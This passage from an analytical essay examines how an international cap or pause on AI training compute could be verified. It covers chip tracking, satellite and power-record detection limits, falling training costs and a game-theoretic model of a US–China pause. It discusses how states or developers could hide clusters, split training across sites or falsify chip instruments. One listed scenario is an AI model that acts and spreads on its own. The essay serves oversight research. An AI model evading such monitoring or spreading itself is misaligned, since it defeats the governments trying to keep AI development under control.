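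Enforcers could also reduce the number of sites by moving the chips. Scher and colleagues would let data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are, provided they can be made secure, and move clusters of fewer than 1,000 into a manageable number of monitored facilities. Owners would still own their chips and could keep using them for permitted work. Governments could encourage owners to cooperate by offering to buy the chips or subsidise the electricity. Inspectors would have far fewer places to watch, but a university that used to keep its cluster on campus would have to use it remotely, under supervision.

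### Where finding facilities becomes hard

These counts all assume that somebody knows where the chips are. If about a million H100-equivalents were unaccounted for, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, they could form three clusters able to reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, 310 able to reach 10^25, or 3,100 able to reach 10^24, so a lower cap requires a more complete search.

Satellite images become unreliable for finding data centres below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, because the cooling equipment stops standing out. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have. Sites with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and sites with 100 can use the packaged air conditioning found on 43% of American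 commercial buildings.

The direct test of this limit is small. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found all the facilities above 10 megawatts in his sample but none of the smaller ones. There were only four of these, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test does not show whether the program can detect sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. A better program or sharper images might find some sites below 10 megawatts. The evidence on cooling is a stronger reason to expect smaller sites to be hard to detect, because it does not depend on one program.

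Utilities can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts in their electricity records, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals have steady loads too. So do cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. The records would give inspectors a list of places to visit, and Scher and colleagues suggest checking every aluminium smelter. With a threshold of 100 kilowatts, the list would be too long to be useful, because millions of American businesses use that much.

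Scher and colleagues also rate how useful each method would be for clusters of different sizes and set a date by which governments should have registered each cluster. Their times to reach 10^24 FLOP assume that the chips run at full speed, so the table also gives the time at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP at full speed | Time at 40% utilisation | Register by | Usefulness of satellite and aerial images |
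|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 7 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3 days | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 29 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | 290 days | Day 100 | None listed |
| 16 | 2 years | 5 years | Year 2 | None listed |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each registration deadline falls at about the time a cluster running at full capacity from the first day would reach the cap. At realistic utilisation, the authorities would have about two and a half times as long. A single H100 would never have to be registered.

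Scher and colleagues agree with Koopmanschap and Barten that images and electricity records are weaker evidence for clusters below 10,000 H100-equivalents, yet they expect governments to register clusters a hundred times smaller. For these, they rely instead on compulsory declarations, sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. Their ratings of these methods are untested judgements, and seem more convincing for a start-up that has failed to register a cluster than for a state that is hiding one. A government can question its own companies and search their premises, but to learn about a secret project abroad it depends on the other state's cooperation, or on spies and informants.

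The danger posed by an undetected cluster depends on the cap. 10,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and about 1.3 × 10^26 in a year. Both are far below a cap of 10^27, so inspectors could use satellites to enforce that cap fairly well against owners who were not trying to hide. The same cluster would break a 10^25 cap in a month and a 10^24 cap in three days. Under these two lower caps, inspectors would have to rely on records and people to find many of the sites that could break the cap.

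Tracking would be harder if owners tried to hide their chips or data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but not impossible to conceal. Such a site could do about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough to exceed even the loosest of the proposed caps.

### Chips and machines outside the counts

Epoch AI's total covers dedicated AI chips from five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras and Groq, whose sales records Scher and colleagues would also collect. It also leaves out older chips, because the data begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest. These omissions make the total too low, but Epoch AI also does not subtract chips that have worn out, which raises it.

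Epoch AI expects these omissions to make little difference to the total, because the stock has grown so fast that the last two years of sales account for most of it. That is reasonable for measuring the industry, but an enforcer with a low cap cannot ignore them. Just 1% of the end-2025 stock is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for some 630 clusters that could each reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Old chips also lack the built-in security features that would let inspectors monitor them remotely, so inspectors would need cameras or outside measurements of power and network traffic. The people affected would probably include universities and small firms that run hardware for as long as it works.

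Linking machines across sites causes a bigger problem for high caps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several facilities with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Someone who wanted to break a cap of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days could in principle use 64 such facilities, though they might need more because training efficiently across distant sites is harder. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor sites of 5,000 chips as well as the few with 320,000. The world had enough chips at the end of 2025 to fill about 4,000 of these smaller sites, so the high cap would lose most of its advantage over a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

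Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because a developer might hide 64 modest buildings more easily than one enormous one but would still have to obtain 320,000 chips. A gap that size might show up in the sales records. They also suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of small groups of chips, such as groups of 128. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, which takes little data, but they could not exchange the much larger volumes needed to train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to install and check the limits, but would not have to read anybody's code.

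Including consumer graphics cards would change the task most. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out, along with ordinary processors, and say it is an open question whether they could be used to break an agreement. They expect training on consumer cards to become easier with methods that need less communication between machines. Every cap discussed so far, even the limit of 16 H100s, concerns companies, governments and research institutions. Counting consumer cards would add millions of people who bought a computer to play games. Monitors might avoid searching homes by watching for bulk purchases, but that would not cover cards already sold or owners who agreed to pool their machines.

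## How the number of machines to watch grows as training becomes cheaper

A cap on training compute protects people only while the models trained below it are harmless, and those models keep improving. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and was more capable, but its training took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a tenth as much compute. A treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed the newer, more capable model but not the older one. A cap that suits a one-year halt may therefore be much too high for a ten-year one.

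### Better methods, better chips and scattered training

Better training methods and data reduce the number of calculations (FLOP) a developer needs to reach a given capability. Since treaty drafters write caps in FLOP, they would have to keep lowering them to continue forbidding the same capability.

Better chips make the same computing power cheaper and let it fit into a smaller building. They don't change the number of calculations or the count in H100-equivalents, since that unit already accounts for speed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that computing performance per dollar rises about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the same money buys 3.7 times as much computing power after five years and almost 14 times as much after ten. The smallest site that satellites can reliably pick out uses about 10 megawatts.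 If newer chips also use less electricity per calculation, a site that size will hold more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and satellites will miss larger clusters than they do today.

Splitting a training run across several sites makes each site easier to hide, though the run itself is no smaller. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists several possible responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lower the number of chips that people may keep outside monitored facilities. They could also leave the search to intelligence agencies, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent cheat might disguise these. Meanwhile, frontier AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient ways to train across distant sites.

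### How fast training is getting cheaper

The most cited estimate of yearly gains in training efficiency comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3. The estimate leaves out post-training, where much recent progress has happened.

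*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score on Epoch AI's capabilities index falls by a factor of about 6 a year. The index combines many tests and reflects some of the gains from post-training. The intervals run from 2 to 50 times a year, depending on the family of models used to estimate how capability rises with compute. The researchers had only 12 models for that step, all versions of Meta's Llama.

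Scher's estimate is the highest, with the training compute needed to reach a given test score falling 16- to 60-fold a year. For each of a series of scores, he took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a trend line through them. The median line falls 16-fold a year, while an average weighted by how reliable he judges each line to be gives nearly 60-fold. Scher calls this catch-up progress because it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing result falls.

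The lines imply yearly gains ranging from twofold to about 30,000-fold. A commenter on the post objected that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. When Scher removed both, the median gain stayed at 16-fold a year and the average fell to 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew that objection. Other objections remain. Developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and newer models often "reason" at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. Scher's overall guess is a 20-fold gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The commenter seems to have expected a similar rate for test scores, predicting that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

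Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and calls the evidence shoddy but good enough to conclude that the gain is probably several-fold a year. Its author, who worked on some of the estimates, guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The review also widens the 95% interval around Ho and colleagues' threefold estimate to between 1.5 and 64 times, after an update to their data.

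For a halt, the right rate probably depends on whether anyone has already built the dangerous model. If somebody has, others can distil it into smaller models, and they know the goal is achievable. Scher gives both as reasons why catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier. If the halt begins before anyone builds such a model, anyone who violates it will have none to copy. The slower estimates then seem more appropriate, which is one advantage of starting a halt early.

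A violator of the halt with a fixed budget would gain from better chips as well as better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". If the halt stopped only the growth in investment, the violator's effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year.

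### A 32,000-chip run after five and ten years

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, or 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the number of chips needed after *t* years is

chips needed = 32,000 ÷ g^t

At a rate of 3 times a year, five years of progress divide the number of chips by 3^5, or 243, leaving about 130. At 1.5 times a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, five years of progress divide it by only 7.6, leaving about 4,200.

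| Yearly gain in efficiency | H100s needed after 5 years | H100s needed after 10 years | Falls below 10,000 H100s after | Falls to 16 H100s after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4,200 | 560 | 2.9 years | 19 years |
| 3 times | 130 | 1, for seven weeks | 13 months | 7 years |
| 6 times | 4 | 1, for about an hour | 8 months | 4 years |
| 16 times | 1, for three days | 1, for under a second | 5 months | 2.7 years |

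The last two columns use the limit for satellites and Scher and colleagues' limit for unmonitored chips. Even at a rate of 3 times a year, the run falls below the satellite limit in just over a year. After five years, a cheat willing to run the chips for a full year would need only about 32.

Distributed training makes the limit of 16 chips matter sooner, because a cheat could train across several clusters of that size. This would take 2,000 clusters today, but only nine after five years if the number of chips needed falls threefold each year. Over that time, the total needed would drop from 32,000 H100s to about 130. The world's stock of chips at the end of 2025 could fill about 630 clusters of 32,000 H100s, or some 150,000 clusters of 130. If the stock also kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be nearly 120 times as large after five years, and the number of possible clusters of any size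 would rise in proportion.

The price falls as well. At the draft treaty's 2025 figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips for the original run would cost about $1 billion. If the computing power needed fell threefold a year, the chips needed after five years would cost about $4 million at 2025 prices, or $1.1 million if performance per dollar also rose 1.3-fold a year. After ten years of both trends, the run would need no more than one H100's worth of computing power, which would cost about $2,300. Millions of people could afford that, compared with the few companies and states that could afford a billion-dollar project.

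Drafters could allow for this by setting the cap well below the dangerous level from the start, but the margin they need grows exponentially with the length of the halt. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the cap must be 1.7 times lower than the dangerous level for a six-month pause, 3 times lower for a one-year pause, and about 59,000 times lower for a ten-year halt. In this example, the ten-year cap is 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would start monitoring training runs. The treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP is 100 times lower than the example's dangerous level. That margin would last a little over four years at the same rate, or about eleven years if the factor were 1.5.

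### Why the numbers may be wrong

Small errors in the estimated yearly rate compound into large ones over a decade. If the true rate is half the estimate, the number of chips needed will be 32 times the prediction after five years and about 1,000 times the prediction after ten. None of the published estimates is precise enough to rule out an error of that size.

The bottom right of the table also looks impossible. Nobody has shown that a single chip could do in under a second the training that now takes 32,000 chips three months. Epoch AI raises a similar doubt about past efficiency gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model's training about a million times as efficient, even though the two designs are not very different.

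Progress could also be faster than in the table. Researchers might discover a new kind of AI that needs much less compute, or AI systems might take over the research. Developers can also make a model more capable by running it for longer on each problem, which a cap on training doesn't limit.

These estimates may also be a poor guide to what would happen during a halt, because they all come from years in which developers were spending more and more on compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A halt would end that growth, and researchers disagree about whether efficiency would then keep improving.

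### Would a halt slow the gains?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured progress appears only in large training runs. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and removed recent improvements one at a time to see how much extra compute it needed. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements they couldn't test, they got a total gain of less than 100-fold, while Ho and colleagues' rate implies 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

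Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2023, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a very small run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

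If this is right, a cap would slow the decline, because developers could not get the full benefit of methods that work best in large runs and would find it harder to tell which new ideas were worth pursuing. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow progress in algorithms.

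But their evidence is thin. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also didn't test different datasets or any innovations from after 2023, which leaves out most of the recent work on reinforcement learning.

Barnett is more pessimistic about compute caps and concludes that, on their own, they are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the experiments that introduced them. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

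He counted only the experiments that researchers published, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that a method holds up in large runs. The compute behind a typical innovation is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, and a strict cap might then slow research more. But researchers under a cap would have a reason to use less compute, which the researchers he studied did not have.

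The two studies are compatible, because a method can take little compute to invent and still help mainly in large runs. The Transformer is the best example. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. No cap yet proposed would have stopped them. But without large training runs, nobody would have learned how much better Transformers become with scale.

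*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) identifies several methods that help at any scale, including FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the Transformer's main operations, and argues that such progress could continue under hardware controls. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute accounts for most of the progress at the frontier, while technical improvements have their largest effects below it. Developers under a cap would be below the frontier, so this suggests they could still make considerable progress.

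Much of the efficiency gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used small training runs to compare improvements in models and datasets since 2019, and found that better data contributed more. But they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Epoch AI also thinks data played a large part, partly because models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. A cap on training would not restrict most of this work. Developers could keep filtering text, and if the halt allowed inference, they could use existing models to write training material for small new ones. DistilBERT, an early model trained on the outputs of a larger one, kept 97% of that model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

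A halt would therefore probably slow the gains without ending them, and the slowdown might fade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a long limit on compute, researchers might develop algorithms that make increasingly good use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. They would have little time to change direction in a halt of a year or two, but plenty in a halt of ten years.

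### What governments could not undo

Once people know how to train a model cheaply, a government can't make it expensive again. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett rates 15 ways of losing control over AI development by how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Developers defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international verification; states fail to deter or punish violations |
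| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training advances; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make agreement harder |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new paradigms emerge or longer inference makes models dangerous; someone develops a dangerous model, releases one, or releases one that can act and spread on its own |

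These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the reasons for several of them are convincing. For instance, if developers learned to make the instruments on their chips give false readings, inspectors could demand to see everything the chips were doing, or cut the power. The halt would still hold, but it would be more intrusive or more expensive.

The largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, so anyone with access can copy one, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Controls on inference would therefore have to cover very small clusters, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

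Lost chips fall in between. Inspectors could in principle find a hidden data centre and bring it under control, but this would take a lot of political support. Barnett thinks the loss might be effectively permanent if chips had spread widely among small owners. He recommends that governments start tracking chips now and encourage small users to rent computing power remotely instead of buying chips. He also warns that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and that governments may recognise one only after passing it.

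### The choice in a long halt

A government that wants a halt to last for many years has to respond to rising efficiency, and it can do so by lowering the cap. If efficiency triples each year, lowering the cap to match would extend monitoring within five years from the companies that own 32,000 chips to universities and start-ups that own 130, and after ten years to anyone with a single H100. Ordinary graphics cards might come next. Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably no longer work if one consumer card were enough to train a dangerous model.

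A government can instead try to slow research. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would need some form of this. Inspectors would then have to monitor researchers too, but fewer machines. If restrictions on research, together with the cap itself, reduced the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to 1.5, a ten-year halt would have to cover clusters down to about 560 H100s, rather than down to single chips. That would spare a great many people from monitoring but subject a much smaller number of scientists to it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of such restrictions to future work, so nobody can yet say whether they could slow research that much.

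The remaining option is to leave the cap where it is and accept that the risk will rise. This might be reasonable if safety research advanced quickly enough during the halt to make the newly trainable models less dangerous. It would be unwise if the halt had been called because nobody knew how to make them safe. A pause of a few months largely avoids the choice. If training becomes 3 times as efficient each year, a cap initially set at half the dangerous level would still be below that level when the pause ended.

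## A multi-year pause between the United States and China

A pause of several years has to hold through much more technical change than one of a few months, and a government that stops for that long will want proof that its rival has stopped too. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes such a pause between the United States and China. The group calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the aim is to spread progress that might otherwise take a single year over perhaps a decade.

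### The plan and its checks

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks whether a deal like Plan A could hold. The two countries reach an agreement in 2029, stop frontier development in 2035, when AI systems match top human experts, and restart in 2040. The plan has four main checks:

- Each side declares its compute.
- Inspectors count chips and audit data centres.
- Training runs take place only in audited clusters.
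- Each side makes its research transparent.

Under Plan A, the pause would last five years, but the checks would have to last about eleven, because supervised development would continue until 2035. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the plan, both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate during the early 2030s. They would send inspectors into the factories that make AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other country could audit. Each country would still regulate its own companies. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, estimate that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1% to 1% more.

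The AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. Even the remaining 1.5% would have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, 1.5% of it will be about 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, roughly what Google owned at the end of 2025.

The group calculates that a state hiding this share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it. Rodriguez and Cox add that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. This is less reassuring during the pause, when the open projects have stopped. A decade from 2029 also ends in 2039, a year before the restart, so the plan may have little time to spare.

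### Why the response window shrinks

Gan models a leading country and a follower during the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. At full speed, the leader would take 18 months to get through this period. Most of the numbers are the AI Futures Project's estimates or Gan's own assumptions, so the results illustrate how an agreement might fail but don't predict when it would.

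Compute doubles every six months in the model, whether or not the countries are pausing. Research speeds up with the square root of compute, so four times as many chips make it only twice as fast. The follower starts six months behind and advances in two ways, by doing its own research and by copying the leader. If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, the time it needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped is

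catch-up time = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

Here *G* is the gap in capability, *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. Copying slows as the gap narrows. In Gan's main example, copying provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, and the follower needs 12 months to make up its six-month lag.

If both countries stop and obey the agreement, the gap between them stays the same, but new chips keep arriving. A follower that secretly resumes work after a year has four times as much compute as before, and its own research goes twice as fast. It would reach the point where the leader stopped in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it resumed after two years, it would need 5.7 months. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme.

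At the start of the pause, a follower that has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing could make up a six-month lag in 4.4 months. Two years later, its research would be four times as fast, and it would need about 1.2 months. A follower that relies on copying gains less from the wait because, in the model, extra chips don't speed up copying.

Inspectors therefore have to detect a breakout faster as the pause goes on. If they took ten months, the leader could still respond in time to a breakout at the start of the pause. But if the breakout began a year into the pause, they would report it more than a month after the follower had caught up.

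### The incentive to cheat

A state deciding whether to cheat has to weigh what it could win against what it would lose if the other side found out in time:

incentive to cheat = (chance of success × gain from a lead) − (chance of being caught × cost of being caught)

Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race. If one country cheats successfully, it gets 3.2 and the country that keeps pausing gets 0.6. To reach these values, Gan assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. The values also depend on how much governments care about survival, control and development costs, which Gan assumes and nobody has measured.

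With these values, a country that cheats successfully gains 0.7 compared with complying. If the other side catches it in time, it loses 1.5, because the other side restarts and both end up in a race. Cheating and complying have the same expected payoff when the chance of being caught is about 32%, since 0.68 × 0.7 and 0.32 × 1.5 are both about 0.48.

At the start of the pause, monitoring that takes 31 months on average to find a cheat gives a 32% chance of finding one within 12 months. The table shows how this changes. The percentages apply only if the countries never improve their original monitoring.

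| Months into the pause | Response window | Chance of catching a cheat in time with the original monitoring | Average time to find a cheat that would still deter | Value of complying after paying for that monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 32% | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 28% | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 24% | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 20% | 19 months | 1.04 |
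| 24 | 5.7 months | 17% | 15 months | 0.70 |

With the original monitoring, the incentive to cheat would rise from zero to 0.33 after two years. Monitoring that detected cheating twice as fast would restore the deterrent. But Gan assumes that the cost of monitoring rises in proportion to its speed, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains by avoiding a race. In the main example, they reach that limit in month 19, when the response window falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost keeps the agreement worthwhile until about month 32, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needed one month to restart, they would reach the limit in month 15, or in month 11 if it needed two.

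A one-in-three chance of detection may deter a state that thinks like the ones in the model, but a breakout would still succeed two times out of three. A government that wanted to reduce the chance of a successful breakout to one in ten would need about six times as much monitoring from the start. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring unless the price fell more than two-thirds below the one Gan assumes.

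Gan represents monitoring by a single number, the rate at which inspectors find cheats. Inspectors could raise it by visiting more often, covering more sites or looking more closely at code and research. Because the model includes only the cost of monitoring, it can't show whether the cheapest method is also the one states would resist most.

The deterrent also depends on a believable threat to resume racing. If racing is dangerous enough, a country that discovers cheating might prefer to keep waiting. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of the danger, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the threat isn't believable until six months of safety research have made racing less deadly. At the original cost of monitoring, the agreement then holds only from about month 6 to month 10.

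However, the main example may exaggerate the temptation to cheat, because it assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. A follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule at month 36 and still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. If only reaching that level first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat.

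### When the two countries are equals

Plan A might make the two countries nearly equal before the pause begins, since they would raise the ceiling together and give everyone access to the resulting AI systems. A country that cheated would then have to build a decisive lead from near parity.

If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed work at the start of the pause, it takes 7 months after one year and 3.9 months after two. Gan's formula gives about 2 months after three years and 1 month after four. At the main example's costs, an agreement between equals would hold for about a year. If a six-month lead were decisive, the agreement could never start.

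Keeping the countries unequal causes a different problem. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment, while Washington would probably reject a plan that gave China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Gan's results support the point about Beijing. If the leader could expect 55% of the control over AI in a contested race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would hold only until month 11.

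### Why compliance could become easier

Cheating becomes more likely to succeed over the course of the pause Gan describes because chips accumulate. More efficient training would raise the chance further. Gan assumes that the gain from a lead and the loss from being caught stay constant, but the two governments could change both.

Better tools would help most directly, by making detection cheaper or faster. Shared benefits would also help, because a state that cheated would have more to lose. Under Plan A, it would risk its access to jointly supervised AI systems. The plan would also put kill switches controlled by the rival in new data centres, or locate the centres in third countries where the rival could destroy them without starting a war. A state that expected to lose its computers would have less to gain from breaking the pause.

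Gan gives a worked example of a shared benefit. If the agreement also required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, the pause would be less dangerous and complying would be more valuable. Raising the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 25 instead of month 19. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but they could do much of that while checking the pause.

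The effect of habit is harder to model. Gan suggests that repeated renewals could strengthen cooperation, because each side would have many more years of it to lose. Arms control offers mixed evidence. START and its successor, New START, lasted for decades. But Russia suspended New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, despite years of successful inspections, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, according to Astral Codex Ten.

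Even with these improvements, it is unclear whether a pause could last the five years that Plan A needs. Gan's main example covers only three years. In a version with slower AI progress and a six-year pause, the agreement held until month 28 with matched safety research. The countries could stop producing new chips so that the response window shrinks more slowly, though more efficient training could still shorten it.

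### Breakout time and the height of the cap

The level of AI capability at which the two countries stop matters, as well as how long they stop. The nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb, so that other states would have time to react if it tried to build one. An AI agreement could similarly set the cap low enough that a cheat would need a year or more to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one.

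This breakout time falls quickly as the cap rises, because a better coding model speeds up the research that produces the next model. Enriching uranium doesn't make later enrichment easier in this way. In Gan's model, a developer working at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance to top-expert AI and only 3 months to cover the second half. If top-expert AI were the danger, a halt at the halfway point would leave three months of warning, even if compute didn't grow during the pause.

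Plan A halts AI at a much higher level of capability than Gan's example, which freezes the leader at the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering. In Gan's model, the same compute does research ten times as fast once AI reaches the level of top human experts. Nobody knows how far that level is from a decisive advantage, but the real response window could be much shorter than Gan's 12 months. Plan A accepts this risk because it relies on expert-level AI to do the safety research that would make a restart possible.

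Governments can lengthen breakout time by lowering the cap or by leaving developers fewer chips. Negotiators should aim for more warning than they need. If they want at least one year, they might plan for two or three, since a breakout time estimated at three years could turn out to be one. Governments would also have to tighten the limits as training methods improved, and in a bad case they might have to order companies to delete their best models.

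### The risk at the restart

Chips that accumulate during a pause create a compute overhang, which could allow a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates how a delay affects a single laboratory whose compute doubles every six months. If the laboratory normally spends half of its compute on capability research, it could wait a year and then follow its original path with only one-eighth of its compute by then.

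In Gan's scenario, a laboratory could spend all of its compute on safety at first, then repeat its original path and put its spare compute into more safety research. This reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but the laboratory's services provide customers with 13% less value over five years. The estimate depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

But the laboratory could also put half of its larger stock back into capability research. It would then complete the original 18-month path in about 11 months after a one-year pause, or 6.5 months after a two-year pause. After a five-year pause, the same formula gives about one month if compute has grown a thousandfold, or just under three months if it has grown 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI's latest figure suggests. Plan A would restart from a higher level, so these figures illustrate the size of the overhang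 and aren't a forecast for 2040.

The countries could limit how much compute goes to capability research after the pause. If a laboratory's compute doubled every six months for five years, it would then need only about 0.05% of that compute to repeat the original path. Auditors would have to notice if it used 0.1% instead, and to decide which experiments counted as safety research. They would therefore need detailed access even after the pause officially ended.

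A fixed restart date protects against cheating late in the pause, because a cheat no longer has time to catch up before everybody else restarts. In the three-year pause described in *Agreements Have a Clock*, this protection begins at about month 32. But Plan A's date is only a guess at when people will be very confident that their AI systems are aligned. If the date were repeatedly postponed, a cheat could gain enough time to break out.

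The benefit of pausing also depends on whether the first country to reach top-expert AI can then prevent a catastrophe in the other. Gan estimates that a two-year joint pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country can do this, but only from 99% to 79% if it can't, because the second country would still have to go through the same dangerous period.

### What distrustful states could verify

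The most detailed evidence on whether two rivals could verify each other's compliance comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. To make the problem hard, the report assumes that developers could split training between distant sites with little loss, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover.

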